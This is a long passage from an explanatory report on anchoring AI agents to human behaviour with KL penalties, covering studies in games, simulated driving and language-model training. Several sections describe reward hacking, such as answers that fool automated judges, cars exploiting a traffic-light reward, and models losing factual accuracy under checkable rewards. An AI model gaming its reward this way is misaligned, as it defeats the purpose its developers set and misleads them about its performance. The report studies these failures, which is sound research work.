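Another approach is to make the proxy harder to exploit and let the agent move further from its anchor. Xu and colleagues start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly draw 64 answers from a language model, picking the one with the highest score. They then train the reward model to score these picks lower relative to ordinary answers, while still predicting the human comparisons in its data. A high score that the data clearly support tends to stay high, because lowering it would make those predictions worse, while a score that is mostly a guess falls.

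The resulting reward model is pessimistic about answers it knows little about, and a KL penalty then became unnecessary in their summarization task:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Summaries that beat human-written ones | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 193 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 12 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114 |

The method's best result is hardly better than that of an ordinary reward model with a penalty. But a policy more than ten times as far from the anchor can be just as good, so distance alone is a crude sign of trouble. The method did better at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for the KL penalty. Xu and colleagues tested only small models on a fixed set of comparisons, and their proof applies only to policies that choose the best of several sampled answers and are well covered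 by the data.

Gradient regularization leaves the reward model as it is and changes how the agent climbs towards a high reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the argument is that false high scores often form sharp peaks, where a slight change in an answer changes its score a great deal. A wrong answer might fool an automated judge only with one particular arrangement of brackets, for example. The agent therefore maximizes

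average proxy reward − γ · ‖gradient‖²,

where the gradient measures how steeply the average reward changes as training adjusts the model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training towards broad plateaus, where the score is less likely to be a fluke.

With gradient regularization, a 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with no penalty. The difference was larger when a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics from a language-model judge that it could fool. Its accuracy reached 67.8% with gradient regularization and 55.5% with a KL penalty, but fell from 37.5% to 1.9% with no penalty. In another mathematics experiment, gradient regularization lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which added little to the total time because generating the answers took over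 seven seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues base their theory on continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, neither of which fits text well. They also warn that the method could favour a broad plateau where the proxy is wrong, and that the problem could not then be detected from the gradient. A reward model that consistently fails to penalise some harm could have such a plateau. Neither this method nor a pessimistic reward model limits how often the agent does things that people would almost never do. The anchor does, so a designer who drops it because average scores have improved loses protection against errors that don't show up in the reward.

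## Search anchored to human play: what games show about the cost

Games make it easier to measure how much strength an agent loses when it is anchored to human play. The score is the true objective, so researchers know how well the agent did, and online servers hold millions of human games for it to imitate. The agents in these studies also plan explicitly, looking ahead from the current position before they move.

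### How anchored search works

An imitation-anchored search starts with a network trained on human games, which predicts how likely a person is to play each possible move. The program then looks ahead to estimate how good the promising moves are, and combines these estimates with the network's probabilities. A coefficient λ, like β in a KL-regularized policy, sets how strongly the program favours moves that people play, with zero meaning no anchor.

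Ordinary chess and Go programs already work much like this. Many use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. At each position along the line, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1),

where Q(a) is the average value found for the move so far, τ(a) is its probability under the network, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Likely moves get a large bonus, which shrinks each time the search tries them. When the line reaches a new position, a value network estimates who is winning, and the search updates its averages. After a fixed number of these explorations, called playouts, the program plays each move with a probability proportional to how often it tried it.

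Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that these probabilities approximately maximize average value minus λ · KL(τ‖π), where λ is about c/√N. The exact solution is

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a loss is worth −1 and a win 1, and that the network gives an ordinary move worth 0 a probability of 90% and a better move worth 0.5 a probability of 10%. After 49 tries, the program plays the better move about 14% of the time if c is 10, 54% if c is 2 and 87% if c is 0.5. If the network learned from human games, changing c therefore changes how human the program's play is.

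### Chess and Go

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tried this with Maia, a family of chess networks that imitate online players of particular ratings. Imitation alone had left these networks weaker than the people they copied. Maia1900, the strongest, learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in very fast games. The researchers added a search of only 50 playouts, and did the same for a Go network trained on professional games. They measured how often the program's top-ranked move matched the one a person had played, and how often the program beat the same network without search.

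| c | Human chess moves predicted | Chess games won | Human Go moves predicted | Go games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

Searching made the programs both stronger and better at predicting people for values of c down to 1. This is probably because people plan, and a network that only imitates their moves misses some of that planning. The improvements fit this explanation. Search improved predictions by only 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100, but by 1.1 points for those around 1900. Among the stronger players, it helped more in slow games, where they had time to think, than in fast ones.

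As c fell below 2, the programs played better but less like people. A program that wins 94% of its games against Maia1900 may still be far weaker than the best chess programs. Jacob and colleagues also did not test their programs against people. Their main measure of human likeness uses only the move the program ranks highest, so it is of little use for judging the moves the program rarely plays.

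### Planning when everyone moves at once

Tree search of this kind does not work when players move simultaneously, because the best move depends on what the others are choosing at the same moment. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders together each turn. Attacks often need support from another player's units, and support works only if it matches the attacker's order exactly. These studies used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and have to guess one another's intentions from their moves.

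For this game, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL-hedge. An imitation network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders. The program then simulates the turn hundreds of times. In round t, each simulated player chooses an action with probability

π_t(a) ∝ exp( (Q_{t−1}(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κ_{t−1} + λ) ).

Here Q_{t−1}(a) is the average reward the action would have earned against the others' choices so far, and κ is a temperature that shrinks towards zero over the rounds. Early rounds are therefore more random, while later ones approach τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the usual solution under a KL penalty. Every simulated player adjusts to the others in this way, and the program then plays its average policy over all the rounds.

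The table shows results for different values of λ. The second column gives the factor by which the rule favours an action that raises the expected score by one percentage point, when κ is negligible. Seven equal players would each average a score of 14.3%.

| λ | Advantage of a one-point gain | Score against six imitators | Score in a mixed group of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 21.1% | 15.6% |
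| 0.01 | 2.7 times | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| 0.001 | 22,000 times | 52.7% | 32.9% |
| 0.0001 | 10⁴³ times | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| 0 | Unlimited | 46.5% | 31.7% |

At a λ of 0.1, the program predicted human orders as well as the imitation network did and scored about 50% more than an equal share. It scored best at 0.001, where it also predicted human orders better than unanchored search did, but its lead over unanchored search in the mixed group could be due to chance. Even with a λ of zero, the program chose from actions that the imitation network had proposed, so the bottom row does not show what a completely free search would do.

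At the most successful setting, the KL penalty hardly limits the program. Jacob and colleagues prove that the program's divergence from the anchor on each turn approaches a value no greater than D/λ nats, where D is the largest possible reward. With scores between 0 and 1, this upper bound is 10 nats when λ is 0.1 and 1,000 nats when λ is 0.001. A bound of 1,000 nats would allow practically any action, so the list of proposals restricts the program much more than the penalty does.

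### An anchor against bad estimates

An anchor can also make an agent stronger by keeping it in situations it can model well. Jacob and colleagues found signs of this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints to score up to 25 points. Their program predicts its hidden cards with a network trained on games between imitators, then estimates each action's value by playing out the rest of the game.

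In Hanabi, two imitators playing together averaged 8.8 points. When both added anchored search with a λ of 10, they averaged 15.2 points and predicted human moves about as well as before. (Hanabi needs larger values of λ because its rewards are larger.) With a λ of 0.5, they scored 23.1 points, but their accuracy at predicting human moves fell from 63.6% to 56.0%. Removing the anchor made both results worse, with a score of 20.2 points and an accuracy of 25.3%. Much of the imitators' weakness came from occasionally playing bad moves to which they gave a low probability, since they averaged 19.7 points when they always played their most probable move.

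The researchers suggest that the network's estimates of hidden cards become less reliable as play moves away from the games it learned from. This fits a comparison in which only one player searched and both always played their favourite move. Unanchored search scored 22.8 with the network's estimates and 23.5 with exact probabilities, while the best anchored search with the network's estimates scored 23.1. In this setting, exact probabilities raised the score more than anchoring did. An agent with a faulty proxy reward faces a related problem. Its estimates may also be least reliable far from human behaviour, but it cannot replace them with an exact calculation of what people want.

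### Learning Diplomacy without people

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, in games against copies of itself. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn, so DORA could not consider them all. It started from the actions its network proposed, changed the orders of a few neighbouring units and kept the variants that did better.

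In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. In the full game, one DORA among six copies of DipNet, an older program that imitates people, scored 22.8%, better than an equal share. Among six copies of SearchBot, a stronger program that adds search to imitation, DORA scored only 11.0%. But a single SearchBot among six DORAs did far worse, at 1.1%.

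DORA had learned to play well with other DORAs, whose habits were different from people's. Several ways of coordinating can work equally well if everyone follows the same one, and self-play can settle on any of them. Even two DORAs from separate training runs could not work together. When one played with six copies of the other, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which of the two played alone. Another agent learned from human games before self-play and kept choosing from actions proposed by a network trained on human play. It scored 36.3% in games with six SearchBots.

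### Diplodocus

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent that combines self-play with piKL. Each simulated player in its training games received a random value of λ, so some played much like the imitation network while others planned more aggressively. Diplodocus learned to evaluate positions assuming that this mixture of players would finish the game.

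The researchers then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one AI, all anonymous, and each of four AI agents played 50 games. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games, based on Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength. The two versions scored 27% and 26% on average, while DORA scored 13% and came 32nd. An agent trained to do as well as possible against the imitation network came sixth, with 23%.

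These scores have standard errors of three or four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The difference between Diplodocus and DORA is more convincing because it also appeared in a separate test among AI agents, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% and DORA scored 13%. An agent that started from human play and then trained without an anchor scored 15% there. Its play became less human as training went on, so starting from human data did not have the same effect as staying anchored to it throughout training.

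However, Diplodocus used a range of λ to predict other players but only 0.0001 to choose its own actions after the first turn. At that setting, an advantage of one percentage point outweighs almost any difference in how often people play two actions. Diplodocus is therefore close to a maximizer with a good model of people, and its success is little evidence of how strong an agent can be when its own actions must stay human-like. One of three experts who reviewed the games noticed that the version trained with the weaker anchor sometimes made moves that no one would expect from a person, and that these were stronger than a person's.

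The studies of chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy measured how strong the agents were and how closely their play resembled human play. None measured harm. Winning was the real objective, so the agents could not score well while defeating the purpose of the score.

### Where human data is unnecessary

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without learning from any human games, and AlphaZero did the same in chess and other games. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an ideal self-play method finds a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average to any opponent. This strategy doesn't depend on the opponent's habits, so the agent doesn't need to learn any conventions.

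Real programs only approximate this ideal. Bakhtin and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat DORA at two-player Diplomacy, and the best won 90.5% of the time, although DORA had beaten top human players.

In games like these, an anchor can weaken an agent. Jacob and colleagues found that even superhuman versions of KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, predicted only about 43% of professionals' moves, compared with 57.8% for their imitation network. An agent that always stayed close to professional play would therefore give up many of KataGo's moves. They also prove that when both players in a two-player zero-sum game use piKL, neither could eventually gain more than about λ · ln(1/p) by switching strategy, where p is the smallest probability the anchor assigns to any action. If p is one in a thousand, the limit is 0.007 at a λ of 0.001 but 0.69 at a λ of 0.1, which allows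 a large loss of strength on a scale from 0 to 1.

Anchoring an agent to human play helps when success depends on human conventions, as in Diplomacy and Hanabi, where the agent needs other players to understand its moves. It also helps when the agent's estimates are poor away from human play. Otherwise, the anchor mainly rules out better moves. The number of players alone does not determine whether an anchor helps, since self-play has also produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, where players seldom need to cooperate.

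### Driving among people

Driving depends heavily on convention. Everyone can drive on the left or on the right, as long as they all choose the same side. Designers can write such rules into the reward, but they may leave some out. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars by pure self-play and found that the cars exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

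In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) instead gave cars a simple reward for reaching their destination and anchored them to 30 minutes of human driving. On the training roads, with every car using the same policy, about 93% reached their destination with or without the anchor. But when one car drove among recordings of human traffic on unfamiliar roads, unanchored cars collided with another vehicle in 27.3% of trials and anchored cars in 14.7%, although the anchored cars left the road slightly more often.

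In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested the idea again with far more self-play, equivalent to about 60 years of driving. This time the reward also penalized collisions and leaving the road. The table shows how cars drove in recorded human traffic with no anchor and with an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving.

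| Measure | No anchor | Human anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions that were the car's fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Progress along the route | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The anchored cars kept a greater distance from other vehicles and gave way more often. They took 64 time steps on average to finish a trip, compared with 38 for the unanchored cars, which were faster partly because they squeezed through narrow gaps. Serious injury becomes much more likely when a collision changes a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour. This happened in 23.3% of the unanchored cars' at-fault collisions and 2.0% of the anchored cars'.

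This is better evidence about safety than the games provide, because the reward left out much of what makes driving considerate and the anchor supplied some of what was missing. But the recorded vehicles could not react to the car, so the results may not carry over to real roads. In the 200 most difficult scenarios, the anchored cars' at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%.

The anchor need not be a very good driver. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchored self-play to a larger imitation model and raised a score for realistic driving from 0.710 to 0.741. With a small anchor that scored only 0.636 on its own, the trained cars still scored 0.732. Chang and colleagues warn that the score can penalize acceptable driving, for example when a car continues safely along a road where the recorded driver turned into a car park.

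In their 2024 and 2026 studies, Cornelisse and her co-authors penalized KL(anchor‖agent), which stays finite even if a car sometimes does something no person would. Their anchors therefore made typical driving more human without ruling out rare, inhuman manoeuvres.

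## What the anchor costs in language models

Developers train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, on problems that a program can grade. The program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution, or whether code passes its tests. Like the score in chess, this kind of reward contains little error for an anchor to guard against, so many developers have dropped the KL penalty since 2025.

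### Why developers dropped the penalty

The usual training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question. It makes the tokens in answers that score above the group's average more likely and the tokens in the other answers less likely. The original version, which DeepSeek used to train R1, also has a KL penalty for moving away from the anchor. The anchor is normally the model before this training, when it had mostly learned to predict human text.

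Two 2025 projects, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, left out the penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) report that DAPO's developers wanted to let the model explore more and to save memory. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the related reason that, on problems that need long reasoning, a strict penalty stops the model from moving far enough from its anchor to learn new ways of reasoning.

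Practice in 2026 is mixed on whether to use a KL penalty. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, treat GRPO without the penalty as standard, while Li and colleagues describe a penalty of β = 0.04 as common. Shah and colleagues note that Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its KL term.

In theory, the KL penalty should hardly reduce accuracy. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy under a penalty with coefficient β multiplies the anchor's odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.04, that is a factor of about 72 billion. On a problem that the anchor solves once in a million attempts, the best policy would fail about once in 72,000 attempts.

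Real training falls short of this, probably in part because a model can't change only its final answers. A new way of reasoning changes the wording of the whole solution, and divergence adds up over its length. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 40 nats over a 2,000-token solution. That divergence would reduce the model's reward by 1.6 points at β = 0.04, which is more than it gains from a right answer, but by only 0.04 points at β = 0.001.

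### Conflicting measurements

Researchers who trained models with and without the penalty have reported very different results. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, averaged the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family over five sets of mathematics problems. Li and colleagues trained larger Qwen models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right. Wang and colleagues averaged single-attempt accuracy over five mathematics tests. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained very small networks to reverse a sequence of seven symbols and rewarded them only if the whole sequence was right.

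| Study | Model or task | Accuracy with KL penalty | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen, 3 billion | 51.0% | 61.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen, 7 billion | 60.2% | 72.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen, 7 billion | 37.8% | 42.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama, 3 billion | 22.0% | 25.1% |
| Kaddour | Reversing seven symbols | 85.5% | 33.4% |

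The strength of the penalty probably explains much of why Han and colleagues found a small gap and Li and colleagues found a large one. Han and colleagues used a β of 0.001, while Li and colleagues used 0.04, forty times as strong. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they raised β. A gap as small as 0.6 points can also easily reverse. When Han and colleagues added a reward for concise answers that drew on the question, removing the penalty lowered average accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%.

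Kaddour's result concerns a different kind of anchor. His networks had never learned from human text, and the penalty measured how far each network had moved from the version of itself that generated the latest batch of answers. Training reused each batch for several updates, so a network without the penalty could drift too far from the answers it was learning from. With sequences of nine or ten symbols, such a network learned almost nothing. Training may therefore need some limit on each update when rewards are rare, but that limit can move with the model and need not keep it close to human behavior.

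A fixed anchor can also steady training. To save time, developers often have some computers generate answers with an older version of the model while other computers update the model. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles this way. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a β of 0.005 stabilized it when they computed the penalty suitably. When they trained the same model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, using only answers from its latest version, it did best with no penalty.

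### What a checkable reward leaves out

A program that checks mathematics gives no reward for knowing facts or admitting ignorance. Li and colleagues tested whether their 3-billion-parameter model kept these abilities while it trained on mathematics. They used TruthfulQA to test factual accuracy and SelfAware to test whether the model recognises questions that have no answer. To measure calibration, they drew ten answers to each question and treated the share that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between this confidence and the model's accuracy.

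| Training | MATH | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 0.102 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 24.9% | 0.210 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 35.1% | 0.125 |
| GRPO, skewed KL penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 35.5% | 0.132 |

Without the penalty, the model gained another 10 points in mathematics but lost 13 in factual accuracy. The anchor preserved abilities that the reward didn't cover. Human driving data similarly made simulated cars drive more considerately.

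Li and colleagues trace the damage to how GRPO assigns credit. The checker grades only the final answer, so training reinforces every token of a successful solution, including mistaken steps that didn't affect the answer. It also discourages every token of a failed solution, including the sound steps. They tested learning from successes and from failures separately, without a penalty. The model trained only on right answers reached 50% on MATH but fell to 37.9% on TruthfulQA, while the one trained only on wrong answers fell to 29% on MATH and 31% on TruthfulQA.

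Their skewed penalty recovers most of what the ordinary one loses in mathematics. It measures the model's divergence from a mixture of 80% its own current policy and 20% the anchor. This limits the divergence for any one token to ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, however unlikely the anchor was to choose that token. But the ordinary penalty is infinite for anything the anchor would never do, and the skewed penalty gives up that safety property.

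### How developers compute the penalty

Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from the answers the model generates. If π is the probability that the model gives a token and γ the probability under the anchor, the two common estimates are

K1 = ln(π/γ) and K3 = γ/π − 1 − ln(γ/π).

For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, measured against a fair one, K1 is 0.59 after heads and −1.61 after tails. K3 is 0.14 after heads and 2.39 after tails. Both average 0.37 nats, the true divergence.

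But an estimate with the right average can still push training in the wrong direction. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which is the quantity that training directly reduces. Shah and colleagues worked out the effect of each choice and tested all four on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
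|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct on average, and training was stable | No penalty on average, only noise, and training was often unstable |
| K3 | Wrong on average, and training collapsed | Acts like a penalty on KL(anchor‖agent) for each token, and training was stable |

GRPO normally adds K3, an estimator of KL divergence, to the loss. A developer may intend this to limit KL(agent‖anchor), but it effectively penalizes KL(anchor‖agent), which does much less to prevent rare actions that no person would take.

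Subtracting K1 from the reward also gave better results than adding K3 to the loss. With β = 0.05, the Qwen model's scores were 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The way other researchers computed the penalty may therefore explain some of the accuracy they lost when using it.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

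How much useful behavior an anchor might rule out depends on what reinforcement learning adds to a model. If training only makes the model choose its existing good solutions more often, a moderate anchor rules out little of value. An anchor can rule out much more if training leads to solutions that the original model would almost never produce.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models caught up or overtook them with many.

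Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one solves only the first.

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, argue that the ordinary KL penalty confines the trained model to solutions the original could already produce. They penalized KL(anchor‖agent) instead and gave the anchor less influence where rewards were low. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 81% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The original model solved 78%, and one trained by GRPO with the ordinary penalty solved 74%. On the 2025 problems, the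 figures were 71%, 65% and 66%, in the same order. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the new method did worse than its original on the 2024 problems.

Wang and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. They measured how many problems each model solved at least once in 16 or 256 attempts, depending on the test.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
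| Qwen, 7 billion | 71.9% | 70.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion, specialized in mathematics | 77.0% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 55.1% | 43.8% | 47.0% |

Without the penalty, all three models solved fewer problems than before training, and two did worse than they had with it. This suggests that the penalty was not the main obstacle to solving a wider range of problems. A more basic obstacle is that training can't reinforce a solution the model never samples. Researchers in these experiments typically drew 5 to 16 answers per question, so a solution with a one-in-a-million chance would almost never appear. Such a solution may become more likely as the model learns from easier problems, which is one way training could add abilities.

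Some evidence suggests that it does. Even with the ordinary penalty, the GRPO models that Deng and colleagues trained solved between 12.5% and 25% of the AIME problems on which the original models had scored zero. Luck could explain part of this. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 attempts in a row, and a 40% chance of solving it at least once in another 1,024.

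Guessing is also a difficulty because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt as successful only if its reasoning is also correct. They found that trained models kept an advantage by that measure, even with many attempts.

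The dispute remains open, but neither side's evidence shows that a moderate KL penalty confines a model to what it could already do. At β = 0.04, the reward for a right answer can in principle outweigh the penalty for choosing a solution that the anchor would produce once in tens of billions of attempts.

### Lost variety

Training can make a model repeat one solution even when others are just as good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this follows from maximizing average reward and does not require poor exploration. In a simplified model of training, the probabilities of two outcomes i and j change according to

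d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a is the amount by which an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. Suppose a model gives one right answer 50% of the time, another right answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer the remaining 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both right answers. The right-hand side is then 0.10 − 0.06, which is positive, and the more common answer pulls ahead of the other although both are equally good. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, but nothing reverses it.

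With an exact KL penalty, the best policy would keep the two right answers at the anchor's ratio of five to three. Sinha and colleagues object that the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. They divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. On a simulated grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. This correction could be dangerous with an imperfect reward, because it makes outcomes with equal scores equally common. A harmful action that people rarely take could become as common as an ordinary good one.

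Wang and colleagues say that learning from mistakes can also narrow a model's range. When training makes a wrong token less likely, most of the freed probability goes to tokens that were already likely. Their method uses the anchor only after a wrong answer, when it also raises the combined probability of the anchor's eight most likely tokens, excluding the one the model just used.

For the Qwen model specialized in mathematics, this method raised single-attempt accuracy to 50.7%, compared with 48.7% for GRPO without a penalty and 44.5% with one. The share of problems the model solved at least once rose to 78.1%. All three models were more accurate on a single attempt with this method than with ordinary GRPO, so an anchor need not reduce accuracy. But the method doesn't limit departures that earn a reward, which are the dangerous ones when the reward is a faulty proxy.

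### Beyond the human level

By late 2026, models first trained to imitate human text had proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Starting from imitation therefore doesn't limit a model to what people can already do.

However, we can't tell from a finished proof how far training moved the model from its anchor, or whether its developers used a KL penalty at all. The comparisons with and without a penalty described here used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how much an anchor would reduce a leading model's performance. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for removing the anchor, because a program that checks every step of a proof will rarely reward a wrong answer.

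## Many rounds of copying and improving, and what the human case shows

An anchor limits how far an agent can move from human behavior only while the anchor stays fixed. Some developers replace it during training with the improved policy and measure later changes from that policy instead. This is called an anchor reset. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a moving anchor as standard practice for the type of algorithm it uses. After enough resets, an agent can end up far from anything people do, even if it stayed within the limit in every round.

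### How the rounds add up

Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each action's anchor probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If that policy becomes the new anchor and the reward stays the same, the next round multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds the ideal policy is

π_k(a) ∝ γ(a) · exp(k · r(a)/β),

where γ is the original anchor. As Ackermann and colleagues point out, a single round with a penalty of β/k would produce the same policy. The table applies this to the earlier example of a common, an uncommon and a rare action, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and a penalty of β = 2 in every round.

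| Rounds | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Single-round penalty with the same result | KL divergence from the original anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | – | 0 nats |
| 1 | 83% | 15% | 1.4% | 2 | 0.07 nats |
| 2 | 27% | 8% | 65% | 1 | 5.4 nats |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.67 | 9.1 nats |

A designer might choose β = 2 because a 1.4% chance of the rare action seemed tolerable. One reset raises that chance to 65%, although the penalty is as strong as before.

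In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, the agent counts the same evidence twice. Using a new proxy in each round, built from new human comparisons, would reduce this double counting. If the proxies' errors were independent, their sum would grow only with the square root of the number of rounds, while the part of the reward that reflects true quality would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But a flaw shared by all the proxies would grow as fast as the part that reflects true quality.

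Hard limits compound too. If a 0.1-quantilizer's behaviour becomes the next anchor, two rounds produce a 0.01-quantilizer and six produce a one-in-a-million quantilizer. With a KL budget, the total divergence from the original anchor can exceed the sum of the rounds' budgets. Suppose utility is standard normal under the anchor and each round allows 0.5 nats, enough to raise average utility by one standard deviation. After ten rounds, the average has risen by ten standard deviations and the agent is 50 nats from the original anchor. A single budget of 5 nats, measured from the original anchor, would have allowed a rise of only 3.2 standard deviations.

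Resets cannot make an action possible if the anchor gives it a probability of exactly zero. But *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that language models usually give every token some probability, even though the probability of a whole text can be extremely small. In the example, each round makes the rare action 148 times likelier relative to the common one. Even an action that began a trillion times less likely than the common one would overtake it in six rounds.

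Real training moves more slowly, because each round stops before it reaches the ideal policy. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model for eight rounds, with a new anchor after each. The model chose which safety test to run next in one task and the next step in checking a physics solution in the other. The formula predicted the direction of the changes fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 between predicted and measured changes in probability. But the penalty that best fitted the results was 3.0 times the ideal penalty in one task and 3.5 times in the other, so eight real rounds moved the model about as far as two or three ideal ones.

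### What resets do in practice

Developers reset anchors because a fixed anchor can eventually hold back learning. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in the NVIDIA report *Scaling Up RL*, kept a KL penalty when others were dropping it, because they found that it steadied training and preserved variety in the model's answers. But as training went on, the penalty could grow until it dominated the reward and the model nearly stopped learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs and moved the anchor to a recent version of the model when scores stalled or fell. Scores on programming-contest problems dropped sharply when they extended the first run without a reset, but the model resumed improving after one.

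By the end, Liu and colleagues had raised the model's scores by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the requested format. The gains also can't all be attributed to resetting the anchor, because each reset restarted the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights), and the researchers often changed the training data, the reward or the number of sampled answers between runs. Their penalty was only β = 0.0001, so it would take 10,000 nats of divergence to cancel the reward for one right answer. The original anchor can hardly have ruled out any good solution in principle, so the resets probably helped by making the training more stable.

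Ackermann and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by tuning the penalty separately for a fixed anchor and for regular resets. The table shows how often each model's answers beat reference answers. A gold reward model judged the summaries, and a language model judged the replies to general instructions.

| Task and model | Fixed anchor | Anchor resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
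| Summaries, Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen, 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% |
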